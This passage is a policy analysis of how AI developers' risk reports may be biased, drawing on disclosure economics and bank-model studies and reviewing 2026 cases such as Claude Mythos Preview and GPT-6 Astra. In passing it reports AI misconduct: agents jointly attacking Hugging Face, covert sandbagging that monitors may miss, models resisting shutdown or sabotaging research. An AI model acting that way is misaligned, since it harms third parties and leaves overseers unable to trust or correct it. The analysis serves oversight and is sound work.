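- The developer describes its monitoring in detail but doesn't give the share of activity it covers, especially in testing and training.
- An outside tester with a new scenario got a much worse result than the developer did with its own.
- After an incident, the developer built a test that closely resembles it and reports that the new model passes. That is good news about a repeat of the same incident, but says much less about the next one.
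- Outsiders discovered the last incident before the developer did.
- The rating has changed, or has stayed the same after an incident, and the developer doesn't explain which of its earlier claims turned out to be wrong.

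## Why a developer may understate or overstate risk

Officials should be more suspicious of a doubtful claim or a gap in the evidence when it benefits the developer. This rule is easy to apply to a chemical company, which nearly always gains from making its product look safe. It is harder to apply to an AI developer, which can gain from making a risk look either small or large and may have reasons to do both at around the same time.

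### What a developer can gain

A developer that understates a risk avoids the requirements that the law and its own framework attach to a high one. Crossing a risk threshold may require tighter security and closer monitoring, which slow down staff, and may delay a release. If a company expects to earn $100 million a month from a new model, two more months of testing would cost it $200 million in sales, 200 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation. A low rating also gives auditors less reason to look closely and, if someone later sues, leaves less written evidence that the company knew of a danger.

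In *Audit Cards*, a study of how evaluators report their work, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) note that AI developers have a vested interest in favourable audit results. They add that companies in other fields have strong incentives to game audits and to influence how auditors report them.

The gains from overstating risk are less obvious. The ability to automate AI research is both dangerous and valuable, so a company that warns that its models may soon build their successors is also telling investors that it may soon pull ahead of its rivals. Customers may want the model that sounds most powerful, and researchers may want to join the company that seems to be doing the most important work. Legislators consult people who appear to understand a danger, so a company that warns of one may get to suggest rules that match what it already does.

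Rules that a company proposes may burden its competitors more than the company itself, though how much depends on the rules. The American state laws place most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so they do little to hold back start-ups, and the large companies can all afford to write reports. A licence requirement for every developer would do more to hold back competitors.

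A warning can also justify keeping a model from the public when the company has commercial reasons to do so. The company may not have enough chips to serve everyone, or it may fear that competitors will train their own models on its model's answers.

These motives don't apply equally to self-improvement and loss-of-control risk. Investors may like to hear that research is accelerating, but customers don't want to buy an AI agent that disobeys. Other things being equal, an official should therefore worry more about overstatement when a developer describes the pace of its research, and more about understatement when it describes how well its models behave. But a company near a threshold for automated research has a reason to report a slower pace, and one that markets itself as safety-conscious may gain from talking about disobedient models in general, especially other companies'.

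A developer can also understate or overstate risk unintentionally. Some people join AI companies because they fear the technology, and they may see danger in results that others would dismiss. People who have spent a year building a monitoring system may rate it more highly than an outsider would. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers misjudged how AI affected their speed, though they had nothing obvious to gain from the mistake.

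Incentives can bias a risk assessment even when the people writing it are honest. If a company employs two sincere experts, one relaxed about the risk and one alarmed, it can choose which of them writes the report. An official reading the report may not need to know whether the bias is deliberate, but the distinction matters when deciding how to respond, because a penalty can deter lying but can't do much about sincere optimism.

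### When silence is bad news

A hopeful early result in the economic theory of disclosure is that a seller who can withhold information but can't lie does no better than by revealing all of it. Suppose a seller knows how many apples are in a closed box, which could hold anything from zero to 100. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argues that if the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

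Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar result and gives a regulated firm and its regulator as one example. The regulator's best policy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that the firm withholds information only when it is very unfavourable. The firm's best response is to disclose everything.

Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose four developers have run the same sabotage test, and their models misbehaved in 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of runs. If nobody publishes, an official who knows the range assumes 2.5% for each. The developers at 1% and 2% would look better if they published, so they do. The average for the remaining two is 3.5%, so the developer at 3% publishes as well. The official then knows that the last developer's result is 4%, even though it hasn't published.

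If AI developers behaved like this, no law would be needed to make them report. The argument depends on the official knowing that the developer has a result, on others being able to check it, and on publication having no downside for the developer. AI developers often have a plausible commercial reason for silence, such as keeping their plans from rivals. In the example, the developer at 3% would also stay quiet if the harm from publishing outweighed the half a point of reputation it would gain, and the official could no longer tell it from the developer at 4%.

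The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 how unravelling breaks down when the audience can't be sure there is any evidence to withhold. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a simple example in which a seller's test of a product is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces a good result but keeps quiet about a bad one, hoping that buyers will take the silence for an inconclusive test.

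For example, suppose that half of all models are dangerous and that 60% of tests are conclusive. Out of 100 models, 30 test as safe, and their developers publish the results. Another 30 test as dangerous, and their developers stay silent. The other 40 tests are inconclusive, so those developers have nothing to publish, although 20 of their models are dangerous. Of the 70 silent developers, 50 have dangerous models, so an official should put the chance that a silent developer's model is dangerous at about 71%.

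That figure is too high for a developer whose test was truly inconclusive, since its model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and too low for one that is hiding a bad result. If 95% of tests gave a clear answer, a silent developer's model would have about a 95% chance of being dangerous, and silence would be almost as informative as admitting a bad result. It therefore helps to find out which tests a developer ran, and whether they gave clear results, before asking what they showed. An official who knows that a test gave a clear result can treat a refusal to share it much as Milgrom recommends.

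### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman limits his result to statements that an outsider can verify. A doctor can prove which medical school he attended, but a patient can't check the claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", partly because it isn't clear what "best" means. In a system card, outsiders can verify a score on a named test, at least if they can rerun the test, but a claim of "very low risk" is more like the ulcer doctor's claim.

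In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an interested party can communicate when it can say anything without penalty and nobody can verify what it says. In a simple example, a model's risk runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. An official wants the restrictions on the model to match its risk. The developer wants them 10 points looser, and dislikes restrictions that are tighter or looser than that equally.

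In this case, a developer can't credibly report an exact number. If the official believed such reports, a developer at 50 would report 40. The official would learn to add 10, the developer would subtract more, and the reports would soon be uninformative. But a developer can credibly report one of two broad categories. Suppose "low" means 0 to 70, "high" means 70 to 100, and the official responds with the middle of the reported range, which is 35 or 85. A developer at exactly 70 wants restrictions of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Developers below 70 do better by saying "low" and those above 70 do better by saying "high", so both tell the truth.

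With a bias of 10 points, at most two categories can work. With a bias of 5 points there could be three, and with 25 or more the official could learn nothing from any statement. In the two-category case, the reassuring word covers much more of the scale than the alarming one, because the official has to allow for developers that would like to apply it too broadly.

Anthropic may describe the risk as "very low" because it has no numerical estimate, so the wording alone does not show bias. False-statement rules also place some limits on what developers can say. But the example suggests that asking a developer for a finer scale may not produce better information unless the developer also provides evidence that someone can check.

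A seller who can't prove quality can sometimes promise to pay if the product fails. Grossman observes that buyers can tell when a car breaks down, even though they can't easily judge how well the manufacturer built it. If worse cars break down more often, a full warranty serves the same purpose as a provable claim about quality, and buyers should distrust a seller who offers less. An AI developer could similarly agree to pay for any harm its agents do to other companies' systems. This would work reasonably well for something like a break-in during a test, but badly for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns, and promising to pay more than that costs the company nothing extra.

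Michael Spence proposed another solution in 1973. As Milgrom summarises it, talented workers buy more education than others to show employers that they are talented. The signal works only if less talented workers don't find the same education worthwhile, for instance because the courses are harder for them. Otherwise everyone would enrol and employers couldn't tell who was talented.

A warning about AI could work the same way if it came with a pause. Suppose a public warning is worth $150 million in attention and influence to any developer. If people believe warnings without a pause, every developer warns. Now suppose people believe a warning only if the developer also holds its model back for a month, at a cost of $300 million in sales. A developer with a low-risk model would lose $150 million overall, so it doesn't warn. A developer with a dangerous model expects the pause to save it $200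 million in damage from incidents, so it expects to gain $50 million overall and warns.

The pause has to be long enough that the developer with the low-risk model would not profit from a warning. If the official accepted a week's pause, at a cost of $75 million, that developer would still make $75 million from its warning, and the official could not tell the two companies apart. A month's pause is informative because it costs the two companies different amounts. An expensive gesture that cost both the same might not distinguish them.

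### What a warning is worth

If 100 of 1,000 models pose a high risk, an official who knows nothing else about a model would put its chance of high risk at 10%. If developers issue warnings for 90% of the high-risk models, that makes 90 warnings. To update the 10% estimate after a warning using Bayes' rule, the official also needs to know how often developers of the other 900 models warn.

If 100 of 1,000 models are high-risk and developers issue warnings about 90 of them, the value of a warning depends on how often developers of low-risk models also issue one. If they do so 5% of the time, they add 45 warnings. Then 90 of the 135 warnings concern high-risk models, so a warning raises the probability that a model is high-risk from 10% to 67%. If warnings are good for business and developers of low-risk models issue them half the time, they add 450. Then only 90 of the 540 warnings concern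 high-risk models, and a warning raises the probability to only 17%.

The developers of dangerous models behave the same way in both cases, and only the number of other developers who do the same changes. A sincere developer can therefore be disbelieved because of what its competitors say.

The official usually doesn't know which of the two situations he is in. If he thinks they are equally likely, developers of low-risk models would warn 27.5% of the time on average, and a warning would raise the probability to about 27%. This is closer to 17% than to 67% because hearing a warning is itself some evidence that warnings are common.

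The same arithmetic applies to reports of low risk. If 95% of the 900 developers with low-risk models report a low risk, they produce 855 reports. If only 10% of the 100 developers with high-risk models do the same, they add 10, and a report of low risk lowers the probability of high risk from 10% to about 1%. But if 80% of them do so, they add 80, and the probability falls only to 8.6%. A report of low risk should therefore barely change an official's estimate if nearly every developer would have written it regardless of what they found.

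These rates are invented, and nobody has enough cases to measure the real ones. But they show that judging a warning requires estimating both how likely a developer would be to give it if its model were dangerous and how likely it would be to give the same warning if its model were safe.

### Tests that a developer would rather not run

Laws that compel disclosure of test results can discourage testing, since nobody has to disclose the result of a test that never took place. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite described this problem in 1985.

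Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous, that a developer doesn't know whether its own is among them, and that testing is free. The regulator's restrictions cost the developer $150 million if the regulator knows the model is dangerous, $20 million if the model is untested, and nothing if the regulator knows it is safe. If the developer must hand over every result, testing has an expected cost of $30 million, because there is a 20% chance of losing $150 million. Not testing costs only $20 million, so the developer doesn't test.

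If disclosure is voluntary, a developer that tests can publish a good result, or keep quiet about a bad one and look like a company that never tested, so every developer is better off testing. Once the regulator realises this, it treats silence as a bad result and imposes the full $150 million. The regulator can then tell whether each developer's result was good or bad, whereas it learned nothing under the compulsory rule.

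The voluntary rule does so well here only because the regulator is willing to punish silence severely and the developer can't prove that it didn't test. Real regulators would struggle to defend such severe punishment in court. A developer also has its own reasons to find out whether its model is dangerous, such as preventing the model from sabotaging its research, so the example overstates the problem, though the incentive behind it is real.

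According to the summary in *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell concluded in 2012 that a firm required to disclose what it knows about a dangerous product's risks may gather less information about them. *Regulating a Model* extends the idea by asking whether a regulator should want to see everything, even when looking is free.

In one example, a bank is considering a project that costs $1 and pays either $2 or nothing. There are four equally likely situations, in which the project's expected profit is −$0.80, −$0.20, −$0.20 and +$0.60. The regulator wants the project to go ahead only in the last situation. The bank's owners would also like to go ahead in one of the situations where the project is expected to lose $0.20, because the bank's lenders would bear much of the loss.

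If the regulator can see everything the bank learns, the bank does only a crude analysis that shows whether it is in the worst situation. If it isn't, the project is worth doing on average across the other three situations, so the regulator allows it in all of them. If the regulator agrees not to look at a second, more detailed analysis, the bank does one and uses it to avoid the losing situation that its owners also want to avoid. The regulator gets a better result by seeing less, because the expected profit doubles from 5 cents to 10.

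In the same example, though, if the bank owes its lenders 80 cents instead of a dollar, its owners bear more of the losses. They then want the detailed analysis even when the regulator will read it, so the regulator should read everything. Leitner and Yilmaz conclude that less monitoring helps only when the bank gains a moderate amount from the information. Full monitoring is best when the bank gains a lot, because it will produce the information anyway, and when it gains very little, because the regulator would have to give up almost all monitoring to get any.

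A regulator can probably ask for everything a developer knows about the pace of its research without discouraging the developer from measuring it, because the company needs those measurements to decide how to spend its computing budget. Developers are more likely to cut back on tests of whether a model would sabotage them, since these tests take staff time, can bring bad news, and do little for sales even when the result is good.

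SB 53 leaves developers some room to understate risk, since a developer that assesses less has less to report in its quarterly summary. It can't simply drop a test it committed to in its published framework, but it can commit to fewer tests in the next version.

### What banks did with their own risk models

Banking regulators have relied on companies' own risk assessments for much longer than AI regulators have, and researchers have been able to compare those assessments with what happened. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses), and riskier loans require more of it. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could ask to use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate reduced the capital the bank needed, which saved it money.

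*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) uses the German central bank's records of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks it covers, only 45 applied to use their own risk models, but these made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time over several years. So at any moment, the same bank had risk estimates that determined its capital requirements for some loans and estimates that didn't yet affect them for others.

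| Loans from the 45 banks | Bank's estimate sets its capital | Bank's estimate doesn't affect its capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.9% | 7.7% |

The estimates used to set capital were too low every year, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The other estimates were about right in the first year and slightly too high after that.

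Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company in the same year from two banks, because banks might have moved different kinds of loan to the new system first. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default, but only one needed its estimate for its capital calculation. That bank had something to gain from a low estimate, and it tended to give the lower figure. It also tended to charge a higher interest rate, which suggests that it knew about the risk it wasn't reporting. The gap between the default estimates was larger under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

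In a 2022 study, Behn and colleagues concluded that banks had systematically underreported risk, and that banks with more to gain had underreported it more.

Large companies often borrow from a group of banks at once, and each bank reports its own estimate of the borrower's risk. An American study, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), compared estimates from 15 very large banks on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks that were short of capital gave lower estimates. The difference in the estimated chance of default was as large as one percentage point, which could change the amount that the rules count as at risk by 33% for a typical loan.

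Plosser and Santos tested whether banks with little capital were just more optimistic, and held little capital for that reason. When they controlled for each bank's lasting habits, including its general attitude to risk, the link between a bank's capital and its estimates remained. They also found that the estimates of banks with little capital explained the interest rates on their loans less well. An optimistic bank's estimates should still match the rates it charges, so these banks seem more likely to have reported one estimate and used another to set rates. The revised version that Plosser and Santos published in 2018 still pointed to underreporting.

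The German study found the most bias for the safest borrowers, while the American study found more for riskier ones. Both studies attributed the pattern to the capital formula, under which required capital rises steeply at low risk and then levels off. The German study's explanation was that banks shade their estimates where a small change saves the most capital. The American study's was that banks need a bigger change among risky borrowers to save the same amount. These explanations could both be true of different measures of bias, but a theory that can explain either pattern gets only modest support from finding one of them. The comparisons between loans to the same company are much stronger evidence.

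### How far this carries over to AI

Banks could use a formula to calculate how much capital a lower risk estimate would save them. An AI developer can't put a figure on the benefit of calling a risk "low" instead of "moderate", so bias should be less systematic in AI reports than in the banks' estimates. The banks also gained only from understating risk, so the studies of them provide no evidence about overstatement.

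In other ways, self-assessment looks less reliable in AI than in banking. The researchers could detect the bias in banks' estimates because they could see which of thousands of borrowers defaulted, but nobody can check an estimate of catastrophic risk that way. Several banks also rated the same borrower, whereas an AI developer is usually the only one with full information about its model. A developer also has much more freedom to choose what it measures than a German bank did.

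German supervision was also far more demanding than anything AI developers face in California. Supervisors approved each model, carried out on-site audits, and required banks to check their estimates against actual defaults every year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommends a policy of "trust but verify". The German supervisors did verify banks' estimates, but the underreporting persisted to the end of the study. Verification may well have reduced it, but the study can't show that.

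The comparison with interest rates may be the most useful idea to borrow. A bank had to get the risk roughly right when it set a rate, because it would lose money otherwise. Officials can look for decisions in which an AI developer would similarly be harmed by deceiving itself about risk, such as how much it spends on guarding an internal model, which tasks it won't give its agents, and what it tells its insurers. If a developer reports that a model is very unlikely to misbehave but won't let it touch the company's payroll system, that refusal deserves some weight, though it may have an innocent explanation, such as a general rule about payroll.

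Regulators can also compare a developer's risk assessment with its statements to other audiences. An official who read Anthropic's November prospectus alongside its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 would have learned more about where the company stood on automated research than from either document alone.

The German study also offers some support for the suspicion that complex rules favour large companies. Only the largest banks found it worthwhile to build approved models, and Behn and colleagues estimate that these banks then increased their lending by about 9% relative to the rest. The large banks benefited, but this doesn't show that they asked for the rules. The rules also lowered capital requirements for banks that used their own models, to encourage them to do so, and no AI law offers a comparable reward.

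### Are the incentives to mislead in writing weak?

There is a good case that AI developers have little reason to mislead in a formal report, whatever their executives say in public. A company that wants to excite investors can give an interview, and few investors will read the evaluation section of a long system card, so exaggerating there would gain it little. A false statement in the card also carries legal risk, and any of the dozens of employees who know what the tests showed might resign and talk. Once a model is released, outsiders can run their own tests. Charnock and colleagues add that disclosure can reassure a company's board and safety staff, who are hard to fool and whose departure would hurt the company.

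A developer may also gain little by understating risk. If crossing a threshold in its own framework only obliges it to write another report, it has little reason to pretend that it hasn't crossed. Developers also publish damaging results. OpenAI admitted that it would probably miss covert sandbagging by GPT-6 Astra, an admission it would have had reason to leave out if its aim were to look safe.

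This argument is persuasive about outright lies but less so about anything short of a lie, which is mostly what the banking studies cover. A bank can underreport without inventing a number, by choosing a favourable sample of past loans or a favourable assumption about recovery, and it could defend either choice to a supervisor. Developers have the same latitude over prompts, comparison periods and the wording of a rating. A rule against false statements hardly restricts such choices, and an employee who disagrees with one would be reporting a technical objection more than a scandal.

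Evaluation reports give mixed evidence on whether developers omit details strategically. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they described their methods and circumstances, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a thorough account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, but 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. The missing details are the ones that would reveal a conflict of interest, but neglect explains the gaps at least as well as strategy does. The reports from METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, neither of which was selling a model, also scored zero on selection and payment, and the only three reports with any information on the subject came from developers.

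Outside testing disciplines what a developer writes about a released model, but does much less for internal ones.

The remaining argument is that developers have little to gain from misreporting, which seems right for now but is the argument most likely to stop being true. Plosser and Santos compare their subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The German banks provide something close to a direct test. The same 45 banks, in the same years, produced fairly accurate estimates when nothing depended on them and low ones when the estimates affected how much capital they had to hold. If a legislature ties a pause or a tax to the share of research that AI leads, it should expect developers to measure that share differently afterwards, and a developer's past candour will be a poor guide to what it then reports.

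## Telling a strategic warning from an informative one

AI companies also talk about risk outside their formal assessments, in essays and interviews and at launch events, where fewer rules apply and the audience includes investors and legislators. When a company says it fears its own technology, some listeners assume it is marketing and others treat it as a confession. An official can usually judge the statement better by applying five tests.

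### Five tests

A warning is informative when a company that didn't believe it would find it too expensive to give, as with the month-long pause in the signalling example. A delayed product costs the company sales, so it is stronger evidence than an essay, which costs almost nothing. An official should therefore look for what the company gave up, and then check whether it had some other reason to give it up.

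Another test is whether the statement could turn out to be wrong. A company that says its model can break into an up-to-date browser without human help will look foolish if the model can't, whereas "AI may soon be dangerous" is consistent with almost any future.

A reader can then compare what the company tells investors, lawmakers and the public. Differences of emphasis are normal, but the factual claims should agree. Investors can sue a company over a risk its prospectus left out, so companies list nearly every risk, and an alarming sentence among the risk factors is weaker evidence of fear than it looks.

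The remedy a developer proposes can also help show whether its warning is strategic. A rule can apply equally to every company and still place the smallest burden on the one that proposed it, because that company already complies.

Finally, see whether outsiders can confirm the claim, preferably with tests of their own.

A warning can be both self-serving and true. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) examined Anthropic's proposals on open AI models and judged its cybersecurity concerns credible, but noted that restricted access may favour large AI companies. Cost, consistency and remedy mainly help an official judge whether a company believes its own warning, which does not determine whether the warning is true. Once outsiders have confirmed a specific claim, the company's motive matters much less.

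### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but published only a small version because it feared misuse of the full one. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, and by then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, points out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped write the 2019 announcement. He thinks they have repeated the same routine, "Scare, hype, release," ever since.

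This argument is weak because a cautious company would also hold a model back, watch for harm and release it when none appeared. OpenAI lost little by delaying GPT-2, since it had no product to sell at the time, so the delay is almost no evidence of whether the company was sincere.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. According to DataNorth AI's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*, Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave Apple, Google, Microsoft and other partners access for defensive work, along with up to $100 million in usage credits.

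The next day, Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the testers had switched off a protection that real systems have, that openly available models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. He felt that the public had been played "to a certain degree". But he also called the demonstration proof that regulators needed to get organized, so he didn't dismiss the danger entirely.

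The UK's AISI ran its own tests, which it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In some of them, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level versions, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that it thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. (With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.)

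These results confirm that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended networks by itself. They also partly support Marcus's first objection, because the simulated network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI said it could not be sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

His second objection holds for finding flaws but less well for exploiting them. In July, Fortune (2026) examined a claim that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, had matched Mythos. GLM-5.2 could find many of the same flaws, but there was no sign that it could combine them into working attacks on its own, as Mythos could.

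The evidence on how big a leap Mythos made is mixed. In February, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. But pointestimate's *How good is Mythos?* finds Mythos almost exactly on the trend line on the CyberGym benchmark, where it scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Probably the whole frontier was moving fast and Mythos was not far ahead of its closest rival. If so, the warning about its attack skill was accurate, but the impression that it was uniquely dangerous was exaggerated.

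It is hard to say how much the restriction cost Anthropic. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) gives the company's annual revenue rate in May as $47 billion, which is about $129 million a day. The credits were worth less than a day's revenue, and they introduced the model to some of the world's largest software buyers. The lost sales could have been much larger, unless Anthropic lacked the chips to serve everyone anyway.

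On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company had previously considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Marcus took the release as proof that the danger had been hype, and noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped in between. However, Fable 5 came with safeguards against hacking and some biological requests, and Anthropic still limited access to Mythos 5, which had fewer. A company that had feared the unprotected model would have done the same once it had built safeguards. Outsiders can separately test whether those safeguards were good enough.

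### The June essay on self-improvement

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, after filing to sell shares to the public, according to Isidore's *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself*. Clark told CNN that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal.

Anthropic committed to very little in the essay. It wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. It argued that if one company paused alone, another would take the lead. It also warned that developers could easily hide a training run and would have an enormous incentive to cheat, so the condition for its own pause is unlikely to be met soon.

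Some of its forecasts are specific. Anthropic expected that, if the trend held, AI would manage tasks that take a skilled person days by 2026 and tasks that take weeks by 2027. It also expected Claude to write better code than the company's staff within a year. The task-length forecast may be hard to check, because Mythos Preview was already near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. The broader claim, that self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", is almost impossible to prove wrong.

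In late October Anthropic filed an S-1, which American companies submit before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes further warnings that models might resist shutdown or pass flaws on to their successors, and that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them properly.

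This list adds little to the June essay. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thinks the company downplays the danger considerably and tries to sound as normal as possible. On his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" of self-improvement, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

Anthropic gave the public and investors the same forecast, but presented it to the public mainly as a reason for caution and to investors also as a reason to buy. These uses are consistent, since a technology can be both profitable and dangerous, but the essay would have been useful to Anthropic whether or not its authors were worried. The best evidence for the essay's central claim came later from an outside organization, METR, which estimated in its autumn assessment that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier rate.

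### "Critical" on Tuesday, "AGI" on Thursday

OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra had more obvious downsides for the company. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, a conclusion it had come to only the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and on September 1 it confirmed the Critical rating.

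OpenAI had defined the level in advance in terms of unaided attacks on well-protected systems. It reported that Astra got a perfect score on a public exploit-writing benchmark. OpenAI thought the model might have seen the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. During that test, Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In another assessment, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file.

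Outsiders can check some of this. OpenAI was reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers, who can tell whether they are real, and AISI's simulated attacks showed that Astra was a capable hacker. But neither check establishes that Astra meets the whole definition, and OpenAI itself judged whether it did.

OpenAI released the model on Thursday of the same week. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached it, and left users to decide for themselves about Astra.

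The two announcements are compatible, but the Critical rating is much better grounded than Brockman's remark. OpenAI tied the rating to a written definition and published evidence for it. Brockman's remark wasn't based on an agreed definition, so nobody could prove it wrong. OpenAI also acknowledged at the launch that Astra was harder to monitor and called the decline serious, which a company interested only in excitement would probably have left out.

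A lower rating would have spared OpenAI some of the delay and some of the limits on what customers could do with the model's hacking skills. That makes exaggeration less likely here than in the June essay. But other explanations for the high rating are possible. It advertises Astra to the security professionals whom OpenAI serves through its Daybreak programme. And after the Hugging Face attack, a low rating that later proved wrong would have been disastrous for the company, so it had good reason to err on the high side.

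### The September call for a slower pace

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a group. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

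He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. It has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as one of them for $1 billion over five years, according to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of the $65 billion annual revenue rate that Kahn reports for the summer.

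A pause or a delay to the share offering would have cost far more. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he wasn't worried enough to put off going public. Amodei could answer that pausing alone would achieve little. That may be right, but it would also excuse him from the expensive part of his proposal.

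The forecast about the internet gives a date, but it concerns what a group of agents "could be capable" of. If no such attack has happened by September 2027, Amodei can say that the capability existed but went unused, or that his warning helped prevent the attack. A forecast of how models would score on a fixed attack simulation by September 2027 would have been more useful to a regulator.

The remedy raises the most suspicion. The second step would need a waiver from antitrust law because, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains, competitors normally may not agree to limit how fast they improve their products. Such an agreement would save the leading companies money they spend racing each other and could protect them from competitors that are catching up. But sincere companies would need it too, because if each wants to slow down but fears that its rivals won't,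 none can do so without an agreement. Seeking a waiver therefore doesn't reveal a company's motive, but the details of the agreement could, such as whether the limits apply only to the most advanced models and whether smaller companies may keep catching up.

The chief executives of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's essay within two days. This counts against the idea that the plan was designed to help Anthropic beat OpenAI, but not against the idea that it would help the leading companies as a group. Employees' statements are better evidence, though many employees presumably hold shares. In July, staff at several AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that it asked Washington to support work on the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the signers, went further and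 called for a coordinated slowdown "to survive", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Technical staff, including at Anthropic's main competitor, were therefore raising the concern two months before the essay.

### The accusation of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. In his response to Amodei's essay, President Trump asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Stigler would answer that they seek regulation that benefits their industry.

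In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of being "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then at Meta, responded by accusing companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to stoke fear and shut out open-source competitors. In January 2026 he told an audience of investment professionals, "Do not regulate research and development," and said that doing so would "create regulatory capture by big tech" (CFA Institute, 2026).

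Clark called Sacks' attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us".

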